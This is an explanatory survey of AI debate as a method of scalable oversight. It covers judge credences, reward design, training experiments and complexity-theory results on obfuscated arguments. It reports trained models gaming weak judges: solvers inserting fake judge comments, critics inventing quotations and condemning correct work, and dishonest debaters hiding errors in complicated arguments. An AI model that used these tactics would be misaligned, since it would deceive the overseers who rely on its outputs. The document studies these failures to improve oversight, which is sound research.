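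A confident judge can pass these tests too. Suppose she has the connection between B and R backwards and thinks that a sound analysis has a probability of 0.4 if the result will replicate and 0.8 if it won't. Learning B1 then lowers her credence in R from 0.50 to 0.39, and learning that B1 is false raises it to 0.68. Her expected credence is still 0.50 and she obeys Bayes' rule, but she updates in the wrong direction on every piece of evidence about the analysis.

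Coherence only limits which credences can go together, so many wrong sets of credences are coherent. Some evidence suggests that more coherent judges are also more accurate in practice. In the forecasting experiments by He and colleagues, models with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. He and colleagues couldn't show the same for decisions on whether to accept papers, possibly because acceptance is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. The tests can therefore show that a judge is unreliable, but a judge that passes them still needs to be scored on questions with known answers, as similar as possible to the ones that matter.

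### What to calculate and what to leave to the model

A program should do the arithmetic. The model estimates how probable the evidence would be if the relevant claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The program then calculates the likelihood ratio, updates the whole tree and stores the result outside the conversation. It can also run the coherence tests after each argument and flag any probabilities that fail them.

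*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that recent reasoning models performed about as well when they did the whole update themselves as when a strict framework fixed most of the probability model, which is a reason to give the model more freedom. It still recommends keeping an explicit record of beliefs, so that they stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them. The record seems worth having in a debate even if the model can do the update itself, because people may need to find out which argument changed the verdict.

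The model has to determine which claim an argument addresses, whether it repeats an earlier argument, and whether the tree needs a new claim. The program can't do this, and the model may do it badly. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models to rank the arguments in debate transcripts by strength. They compared the rankings with those of a formula whose input included which arguments supported or attacked which others.

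With plain instructions, the average correlation was 0.11 on a set of short online debates. It rose to 0.46 when the models were given worked examples and reasoned step by step. With the same help, it was 0.43 on an act of the play *Twelve Angry Men* with 11 arguments and 0.33 on an act with 39.

The formula is an imperfect standard because it gives every argument the same starting strength. A model that marks down a false argument may differ from the formula and be correct. The models are also old. Still, the results suggest that a judge shouldn't have to work out the whole structure from a long transcript. Each debater could name the claim its argument addresses, and the opponent could object if the label is wrong.

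The model should also keep stating its credence in the root claim directly, in a separate conversation. Potash's results differed between models, so a developer needs debates with known answers to find out whether to trust the direct credence or the calculated one. When the two are far apart, the developer could send the debate to a second judge.

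## Training AI systems on the judge's verdicts

A judge's credence can serve as the reward in a training loop. One pass through the loop has five steps.

1. A program picks a question.
2. One model argues both sides of a debate about it (self-play).
3. The judge reads the transcript and states a credence in one side's answer.
4. The program converts that credence into a reward for each debater.
5. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that statements like the well-rewarded ones become more probable.

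No step in the training loop requires the right answer, so a developer could run the loop on questions that nobody can check, but nothing in it would correct the judge's mistakes.

The learning algorithm usually compares several attempts. Suppose the model writes four versions of a statement, and after the debates that follow, the judge's credences in its answer are 0.28, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.52. The average is 0.40, so training makes the last version more probable and the first less probable. Adding the same amount to all four rewards would change nothing, because training depends only on the differences between them.

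Two papers train models on debates to improve their reasoning, but do not test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a reasoning model to answer well both alone and after a debate, with rewards based on checkable answers. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues train one model on records of debates among several models, without known answers.

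### Choosing the reward

In the replication debate, R is the claim that a study's result will replicate. The judge's credence in R rose from 0.50 to 0.61 after the reanalysis, then fell to 0.28 when the opponent refuted the data. The table lists the rewards that the debater arguing for R would get under each of four rules. The opponent's rewards are the same amounts with the signs reversed.

| Reward | After the reanalysis | After the refutation | Total |
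|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | – | – | −1 |
| Final credence minus 0.5 | – | – | −0.22 |
| Change in credence at each turn | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Change in log-odds at each turn | +0.46 | −1.39 | −0.93 |

A win-or-lose reward is the same whether the judge's final credence in a losing debater's answer is 0.28 or 0.49, so it encourages a debater who is behind to gamble. Suppose the debater has one turn left and the credence in its answer is 0.28. A sound argument would raise it to 0.45. A bluff has a 30% chance of raising it to 0.60, but if the judge sees through the bluff, the credence falls to 0.05. Under the win-or-lose reward, the sound argument is certain to lose and the bluff wins 30% of the time. If the reward is instead the final credence minus 0.5, the sound argument earns −0.05 and the bluff earns −0.29 on average.

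A graded reward also lets the judge decline to pick a winner. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and Anthropic, describes a judge who should stay at 50%, giving neither debater any reward, unless one side has made a complete case. This applies even if one side argued much better than the other.

If rewards are measured in log-odds, a debater receives the logarithm of each argument's likelihood ratio. In this debate, the rewards for the two arguments would be the same in either order, whereas the changes in credence would be −0.30 and +0.08 if the opponent spoke first. But log-odds have no upper limit. Moving a judge from 0.99 to 0.999 earns a debater 2.31, slightly more than moving her from 0.50 to 0.90, so debaters have a strong reason to keep trying to persuade a judge who is already convinced.

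In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael compared similar options by training one model with each. The models trained on the log-odds and the logarithm of the judge's confidence won 71% and 67% of debates, respectively, against a model trained only on which of two speeches did better. They won 42% and 41% against a model trained on the plain confidence. This suggests that the margin between speeches is worth using and that the plain confidence is a good way to use it, although the comparison measured how well the models won debates, not how accurately the judge decided them.

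All four rewards are open to Demski's objection that an honest judge may give good arguments too little credit early in training.

### Crediting individual turns

Let *c*₀ be the judge's credence before the debate and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ her credences after each turn. The changes add up to

(*c*₁ − *c*₀) + (*c*₂ − *c*₁) + … + (*c*ₙ − *c*ₙ₋₁) = *c*ₙ − *c*₀,

because every credence between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Rewarding each change therefore gives a debater the same total as rewarding the final credence minus the prior. It can only alter which turn gets the credit.

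If the prior is 0.5, as it is for R, this total equals the final credence minus 0.5. With any other prior, the two quantities differ by a fixed amount, which has no effect on training if the debater can't influence the prior. But a debater that chooses its own answer can influence it. Suppose the debater could raise the judge's credence from 0.90 to 0.95 by defending an obvious truth, or from 0.10 to 0.30 by defending an unlikely falsehood. If the prior is subtracted, the debater gets 0.05 for the truth and 0.20 for the falsehood. In that setting, the developer should reward the final credence without subtracting the prior.

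Crediting each turn only with its immediate effect is also risky. Suppose the debater arguing for R falsely says that a second laboratory has replicated the result. The judge's belief in R rises from 0.50 to 0.80, then falls to 0.40 when the opponent exposes the lie. The lie earns +0.30 for its immediate effect, so training would encourage more lies like it. It earns −0.10 if the later drop is counted too.

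Researchers who train AI agents to use tools have the same problem, because the benefit of a useful action may only appear later. *TRACE* (2026) starts from the change in estimated value at each turn, and these changes add up in the way shown above. But a web search may only produce a list of links, and the chance of a right answer jumps later, when the agent opens one of them. *TRACE* therefore gives each turn some credit for the gains of the next few turns, but the credits then no longer add up exactly.

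*A²TGPO* (2026) builds on a method that rewards a turn for raising the probability the model gives to the known right answer. Training on debates would use the judge's credence in place of that probability. This would remove the need for a known answer, but a debater could then earn the reward by misleading the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues dealt with delayed effects by branching the debate. Each time the debater in training spoke, it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. Suppose the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer is 0.7 and 0.5 in the debates that follow one opening, and 0.4 and 0.3 in those that follow the other. The openings' scores are the averages, 0.60 and 0.35. With the researchers' settings, this gap becomes a target preference of about 85% for the first opening. A smaller gap would produce a weaker preference. The lie about the second laboratory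 would score badly under this method if the opponent usually exposed it.

### Training the judge

To improve the judge, a developer needs evidence about which answers are right, because training the judge to agree with her own verdicts would not provide any.

Anthropic trained the debaters and the judge together in 2023. Ansh Radhakrishnan describes the experiment in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The models were all versions of Claude 2, and the questions were about stories hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing its opponent's. The debater's reward was the difference in log-odds between the two answers. The judge learned to predict the correct answers from the arguments.

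On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. Another judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had not simply learned to guess from the questions. However, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. The judge was learning from correct answers throughout, which may account for most of the gain.

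Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, before training the debaters. They used human judges' verdicts and confidence ratings from earlier debates and consultancies. Roughly 10% of the verdicts were wrong. Before this training, the model's stated probabilities were overconfident, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time even though consultants were right only half the time. Training made it more accurate and better calibrated. The best probabilities came from how likely the model was to write each debater's name as the winner, rather than from the percentage it wrote.

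A developer can train a judge on human verdicts without knowing the correct answers, but the judge can learn people's mistakes as well as their good judgement. If the judge keeps a belief tree, the developer needs only the known answers to root claims to train its final credences with a Brier or logarithmic score. To train its credences in the subclaims directly, the developer also has to know which subclaims were true.

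Debate can help with questions that people can't check only if the judge's training carries over from questions that they can. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* calls whether it will a big open question. Even on questions that people can check, judges still make mistakes after practice. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the human judges took part for several months and discussed with the researchers how to judge carefully. They were right about 84% of the time and confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of questions.

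The developer can instead freeze the judge while the debaters train. This requires no known answers, but the debaters can learn the weaknesses of a judge that doesn't change. Updating the judge may remove some of those weaknesses, though it also changes the reward while the debaters are learning from it.

### Debaters with assigned answers

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories hidden from the judge. They did not train the judge. Each debate had two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates, then trained by debating itself. By the end of self-play, its estimated chance of beating an average version of itself had risen from 31% to 67%.

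The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge. The judge then accepted the consultant's answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

To find out why debate did better, they tested two other formats in which consultants who never saw each other's arguments defended both answers. These are the average accuracies over all stages of training:

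| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for both answers accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap between consultancy and debate. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, and one-round debates were just as accurate.

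Training changed how the models argued. The fully trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before self-play, while the consultant quoted fewer and mostly repeated the same quotations in its second speech. The debater's new methods also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge. Across versions of the debater, success with the trained judge and success with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they were learning to please one judge.

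These models are now old. The experiment also can't show that debate training improves a model's own answers, because the experimenter assigns the positions, and half of them are wrong however well the model learns to argue.

### Models that choose their own answers

In two experiments from 2026, the model chose its own answer. One copy solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether to accept it. The main measure was how often the solutions were right, because a developer would probably use the trained solver without a debate.

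Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. Both Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues describe the outcome as mixed, since the solutions became more accurate but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Final accuracy was higher than that of a solver trained on the same judge's verdicts without a critic, but lower than that of a solver trained on the correct answers. The comparison used a single random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

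The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were wrong. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

The solver can keep improving after the judge's probabilities have become badly calibrated, because training only requires the reward to be higher for right answers, whereas a credence has to match how often answers are right. For example, if the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, being right raises the solver's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. The gain would be the same with a judge who accepts 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones.

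Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. The solver and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below 67% and soon rose above it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
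| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

With each method measured at its peak, debate closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers, a gain of only 2 points. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate is better, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with one.

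The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward continued to rise while its accuracy fell, whereas with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training, so training past the peak did little damage.

The solver trained without a critic had learned to cheat by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Solvers trained with a critic didn't learn to insert fake comments, but they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

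Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test and leave for later work the case where a model has learned to misbehave rather than been told to.

They also checked whether debaters forgot how to expose lies, which Irving and colleagues had feared would happen in self-play. They matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Both improved early on and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycles, though a longer run might produce them.

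### What the critic learns

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that was rewarded for every rejected solution, including correct ones. In one version, the critic was instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Another version, instructed to argue against the solver, ended up behaving the same way.

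Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the debaters.

With a weaker judge, whose reasoning was switched off and whose response was limited to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply kept this judge more reliable, and its accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy without a reply. The solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its replies.

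Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict would be better, but this requires known answers. Kenton and colleagues provided these in a separate experiment. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions itself learned to do so reasonably well. One rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or reluctant to change its mind. A critic can therefore recognise an error and still struggle to persuade the judge of it.

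The benefit of training the critic is unclear. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than having none, and they concluded that training both is essential. They also cite work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. In that work, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic helped little. The two studies' models and methods differ too much to settle the question, which matters to developers because training both sides is slower and harder to keep stable.

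### Rewards for subclaims

All of these debaters trained on one verdict or credence for the whole answer. No experiment seems to have rewarded debaters for changing a judge's credences in the subclaims of a belief tree.

The closest proposal is in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a theoretical paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will conflict from one round to the next or, in the last round, differ from a human judgement.

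In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models this way on questions about long stories. Both debaters started as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Larger models voted on whether the subclaims were true, and the estimator was trained to lower its Brier score against those votes. The prover earned rewards for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. The rewards therefore came from labelled subclaims rather than from an independent judge's credences.

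The training failed, as the models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped conveying useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the reward scheme can favour honesty in theory without training ever reaching the honest strategy, and that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. The claim about scale is hard to establish with models this small. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so it may have been unable to do the task under any reward.

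Rewarding subclaims would also create incentives that don't exist when the reward depends only on the root claim. In the replication tree, the successful reanalysis changes four credences:

| Claim | Change in credence |
|---|---|
| R: the result will replicate | +0.11 |
| A: the data are sound | +0.03 |
| B: the analysis is sound | +0.27 |
| B1: the effect survives reanalysis | +0.38 |

If the debater's reward were the sum of these changes, it would get 0.79 for an argument that moved the root claim's credence by 0.11. Evidence near the bottom of the tree would usually earn the most reward because it raises several credences at once. The debater could also increase its reward by splitting one subclaim into three, since a single piece of evidence could then raise the credence of all three.

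Some subclaims have no effect on the root claim. Suppose the tree includes the claim that the study's first author wrote the abstract, and the judge gives this a probability of 0.5 whether or not the result will replicate. Proving it earns the debater 0.50, over four times what the reanalysis earned through R, without changing the credence in R. The opponent would have to dispute a point that it could otherwise have conceded, and the judge would have to read both sides.

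The developer can prevent this by weighting each change by how much the subclaim matters to the root. After the reanalysis, the judge's credence in R would be 0.70 if the data were sound and 0.28 if they weren't, so the weight of A is 0.42. Refuting A lowers its credence from 0.78 to 0, and

0.42 × (0 − 0.78) ≈ −0.33,

which is exactly the change in R. The claim about the abstract has a weight of zero, so proving it earns nothing. The developer must also reward each argument only once, at the claim it addresses. Weighting the changes in both B and B1 after the reanalysis would give the debater 0.11 twice.

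With the right weights, then, rewarding subclaims gives the same result as rewarding the change in the root claim. The tree can show which subclaim earned the reward, but it shouldn't increase the total. The weighting also doesn't stop a debater from misleading the judge about which claims matter. If the debater persuades her that R has a probability of 0.8 if the first author wrote the abstract and 0.2 if not, her credence in R stays at 0.50, but proving the irrelevant claim then raises it to 0.80. The opponent would need to challenge the false link, and a developer can check for this by recording changes to the links as well as the credences.

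## Arguments too large to check, and rules designed to expose them

Some arguments are too long for a judge to read, and no reward scheme can help her weigh steps she never sees. The researchers who proposed debate hoped the debaters would lead her to the one step that decides the question, so she wouldn't have to read most of the argument. This works in theory if the debaters can always find the faulty step. When they can't, a debater can win with a false argument by making it complicated, and theorists have proposed several sets of rules to prevent this.

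### One path down the tree

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes a step that calls a code library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version and settle the dispute without reading the program.

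The debaters choose a path down the tree from the root claim. If a claim is true only when all its subclaims are true, the opponent picks a subclaim it says is false. If a claim is true when at least one subclaim is true, the defender picks one it says is true. A tree with two subclaims under every claim and ten levels below the root has 1,024 claims at the bottom, but the judge checks only one of them. The debater who is right about the root claim can stay right at every level, provided it knows which subclaim to pick.

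Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how much a judge could learn from a debate. They assumed that the judge works in polynomial time, so her effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If she judges answers directly, she can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer has a proof she can check quickly. Finding a school timetable without clashes may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is easy. With a debate between perfect players, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time.

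*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a debate works, using the same repeated halving as the earlier debate about 1,024 features. Suppose Alice reports the result of a computation with a million steps and says what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If her result is wrong, Bob picks a half that doesn't lead where she says it does. After twenty halvings, the judge can check the single step that remains. A computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need only a hundred halvings.

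The result assumes that both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE, which no real system can do. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and finding that out may be much harder than writing the argument was for Alice. The result also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. This shows that a judge can do well after seeing very little of the evidence, but finding a revealing pixel is much easier than finding an error in a long proof.

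### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how many bits (single yes-or-no entries) the judge must read from the question and the debate. In their method, Alice writes the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads the name, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. With a million operations, the name takes 20 bits and the result and inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits.

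The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, she must read at least log₂ *n* bits in total from the question and the debate. Letting her choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits. The paper proves that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are essentially the problems in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but this is the minimum, and their method needs more if the judge's own calculation is large. If the size of that calculation grows with the cube of the question's length, the method takes 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 queries. This is still very few, but a person can rarely judge one bit of a legal opinion without reading the text around it. The paper also assumes debaters with unlimited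 computing power and leaves open what happens when that power is limited.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that when she and her colleagues had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent couldn't locate. This is called an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that the problem arose naturally in these experiments, so training might well lead AI debaters to the same tactic.

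The dishonest debater splits a false answer into subclaims that all look plausible. The opponent disputes one and thereby accepts the others, and the dishonest debater then splits the disputed one too. After several rounds, either the disputed subclaim is true, or it is false but easy to defend because the dishonest debater can rely on the many false claims the opponent has already accepted.

One of the physics questions was about a ball attached to a pole by a string. Suppose the string winds around the pole and the debaters disagree about whether the ball speeds up. If we ignore gravity and friction, it doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion. A dishonest debater could argue that it does from conservation of angular momentum, which doesn't apply here because the string pulls towards the edge of the pole instead of its centre. A physicist would soon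 spot this error in a two-line argument. If the argument has fifty steps about small angles and short intervals, she may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but not know which step to dispute. In the real debate, the honest debater ended up doubting every part of the opponent's argument equally, which anyone could have done knowing only that the conclusion was false.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting complicated arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long. An expert may know from experience that one approach to a problem is messy and another is reliable, but be unable to prove this to the judge.

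The problem is easiest to see in arithmetic. Suppose *x* is the product of two enormous prime numbers. Fast tests can show that *x* isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice falsely claims that *x* is prime. She splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor *x* to find out which. He can only guess, and Alice then divides the range he picks in the same way. The debate almost certainly ends with a number that isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

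Credences show why checking a few steps doesn't help. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, the judge gives each one 0.99, and the conclusion stands only if all of them are right. Her credence in the conclusion should be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The judge should think the argument probably fails, but no step looks worth challenging, since each is almost certainly right. If she checks one step and finds it correct, her credence in the argument rises only from 0.366 to 0.370. She would have to find 90 steps correct before it reached 0.9. Her belief tree at least gives her a reason to reject the argument without finding the flaw, but she would also give 0.37 to a sound argument whose steps looked the same to her.

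### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) prevents obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step in enough detail for a person to judge it. Bob reads the whole argument and names a faulty step, and a person judges only that step. Bob can find it because he no longer has to guess the reasoning behind a broad claim. Alice can't use her trick with the prime number because she would have to list every possible factor separately and would never finish.

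The debate is "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win in on the order of *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows, and people need to be consulted only about the step in dispute. The theory assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say about each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for human judgements that vary at random.

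If a model drafted a contract, for example, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. But the model would also have to write out the reasoning behind every clause. In the programming example, the author would have to document every part of the code thoroughly enough to answer any criticism in advance. This gives up much of the original proposal's appeal, because the debaters could no longer make a broad claim and expand only the part in dispute.

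### Putting probabilities on the other side's subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the broad claims but no longer relies on Bob to find the flaw. Alice, now the prover, splits the claims into subclaims, and Bob, now the estimator, gives the subclaims probabilities. The debate has six steps.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states his credence in the root claim.
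2. Alice says whether Bob's credence in the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The program draws a combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true. If Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier credence, Alice gains on average by having named the direction of his error, and loses if she named the wrong one.
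5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that as the current claim.
6. At the bottom, a person's judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten premises, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the claim a credence of 0 and says that exactly one premise is false and is equally likely to be any of the ten, so he gives each premise 0.9. His credences are consistent, and Alice earns nothing. She then splits one premise into ten parts in the same way, and Bob gives each part 0.99, which is also consistent.

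Alice picks one of these parts for a person to judge and says that 0.99 is too low. She is right 99% of the time and gains 0.01, but the other 1% of the time she loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. If Bob had needed to find the false part, he would have succeeded only once in a hundred tries.

Bob can use the same numbers against a true claim. If all the premises are true, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is then completely wrong about the root claim but wrong by only 0.01 about the premise a person ends up judging, so Alice gains almost nothing for being right. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

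The paper calls this condition stability and measures it with a number ρ (rho). A step is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. If a conclusion needs ten premises, ρ is 10, because if each premise has a 0.1 chance of being false and no two are ever false together, one of them is certain to be false. If a conclusion needs only a majority of its subclaims and has many more than that supporting it, ρ is much smaller. Alice's possible rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that catching Bob late in the debate makes up for anything she lost earlier.

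The main theorem has two parts, for a tree with *d* levels. An honest Alice who can answer every question in a ρ-stable tree can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), whatever Bob does. If Alice isn't always honest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount multiplied by how often her answer is right, and it takes only moderately more computation than hers. Only the first part requires stability, so Bob can still defeat an unstable argument when it is false, but an honest Alice may also lose with one when it is true.

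These guarantees lead to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob chooses the best reply. If the conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at every such equilibrium. In practice, the developer would update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he always had a good reply to her current strategy.

The theorem guarantees Alice's accuracy only on average, so she could still be wrong about a particular question. The proof that Bob has a good strategy uses a method nobody can run, because it requires the correct answers. Training would have to find such a strategy another way, and Guan and Hou's attempt with very small models failed. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 with three subclaims and about a billion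 with ten. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, and the July 2026 version fixes this.

Prover-estimator debate is the theoretical proposal most similar to a belief tree. Both give a probability to every claim they examine and check whether the probabilities at one level fit those at the next. But the paper acknowledges that its rules lack the Bayesian structure of some other proposals and the back-and-forth of ordinary debate. Bob doesn't update by Bayes' rule as arguments arrive, and Alice only splits claims and picks subclaims, so the judge never hears an argument and a reply.

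### Choosing a subclaim at random

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found simpler rules for the same class of problems. Bob picks a subclaim at random or objects that Alice's argument is too fragile, and he no longer estimates probabilities.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, do so. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, and at least 17 of Alice's 66 don't qualify. Without knowing which ones those are, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and find one that doesn't qualify with probability at least 17/66, just over 1/4.

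If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it, but Bob might have to check all 50 to find that paper.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest that must be wrong if it is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

The rules limit how fragile an argument may be. If Alice exceeds the limit, Bob points this out and she loses at once. The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that equals ρ in prover-estimator debate. One random check finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, ρ is just under 4, and for the 50 papers it is 50.

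Bob should sometimes check some subclaims with higher probability than others. Suppose a result counts as reliable if its data are sound and at least two of three replications succeeded, and Alice claims that the data are sound and all three replications succeeded. If the result is unreliable, either the data are bad or at least two replications failed. Bob should check the data with probability 0.4 and each replication with probability 0.2, which gives him at least a 40% chance of finding an error in either case, so ρ is 2.5. If he chose evenly among the four claims, he would find bad data only 25% of the time. Bob can find the right probabilities by solving a standard optimisation problem.

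A full debate works as follows.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. If these answers don't imply what she said about the claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random with the calculated probabilities, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that subclaim.
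5. After *d* levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

If Alice's first answer is false, each random choice keeps her error in the debate with probability at least 1/ρ, so a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/ρ*^d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and the developer would have to run about 190 debates to catch her with 95% probability. That is far less work than checking a whole tree, which would have 970,299 claims at the bottom if each claim had 99 subclaims. But the number of debates grows quickly with depth, and ten levels would need more than a million to expect one success.

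The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice always wins if she has a tree that stays within the limit and she can answer every question in it. If she is wrong, Bob almost certainly catches her after enough debates. These guarantees apply to each question individually. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best for each whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, since Bob doesn't have to adapt his strategy to Alice's.

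However, a dishonest Alice might still win any single debate with a probability of 63/64. A developer who rewarded her based on each verdict would see honest answers win 100% of the time and dishonest ones up to 98.4%, which is a small difference to learn from if the judge's verdicts are at all noisy.

Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do much better under their assumptions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every claim at the bottom asks a different question, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ*^d* human judgements. To be right 95% of the time in the example with three levels, they would need at least 0.9 × 64, or about 58. The proof treats human judgement as a black box that they can consult but not look inside. Some results in complexity theory get around similar limits by using the checker's own program, but nobody can read the program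 for human judgement. The limit wouldn't apply if Bob could recognise false subclaims without consulting the black box, and Li and colleagues suggest looking for rules that use what he knows.

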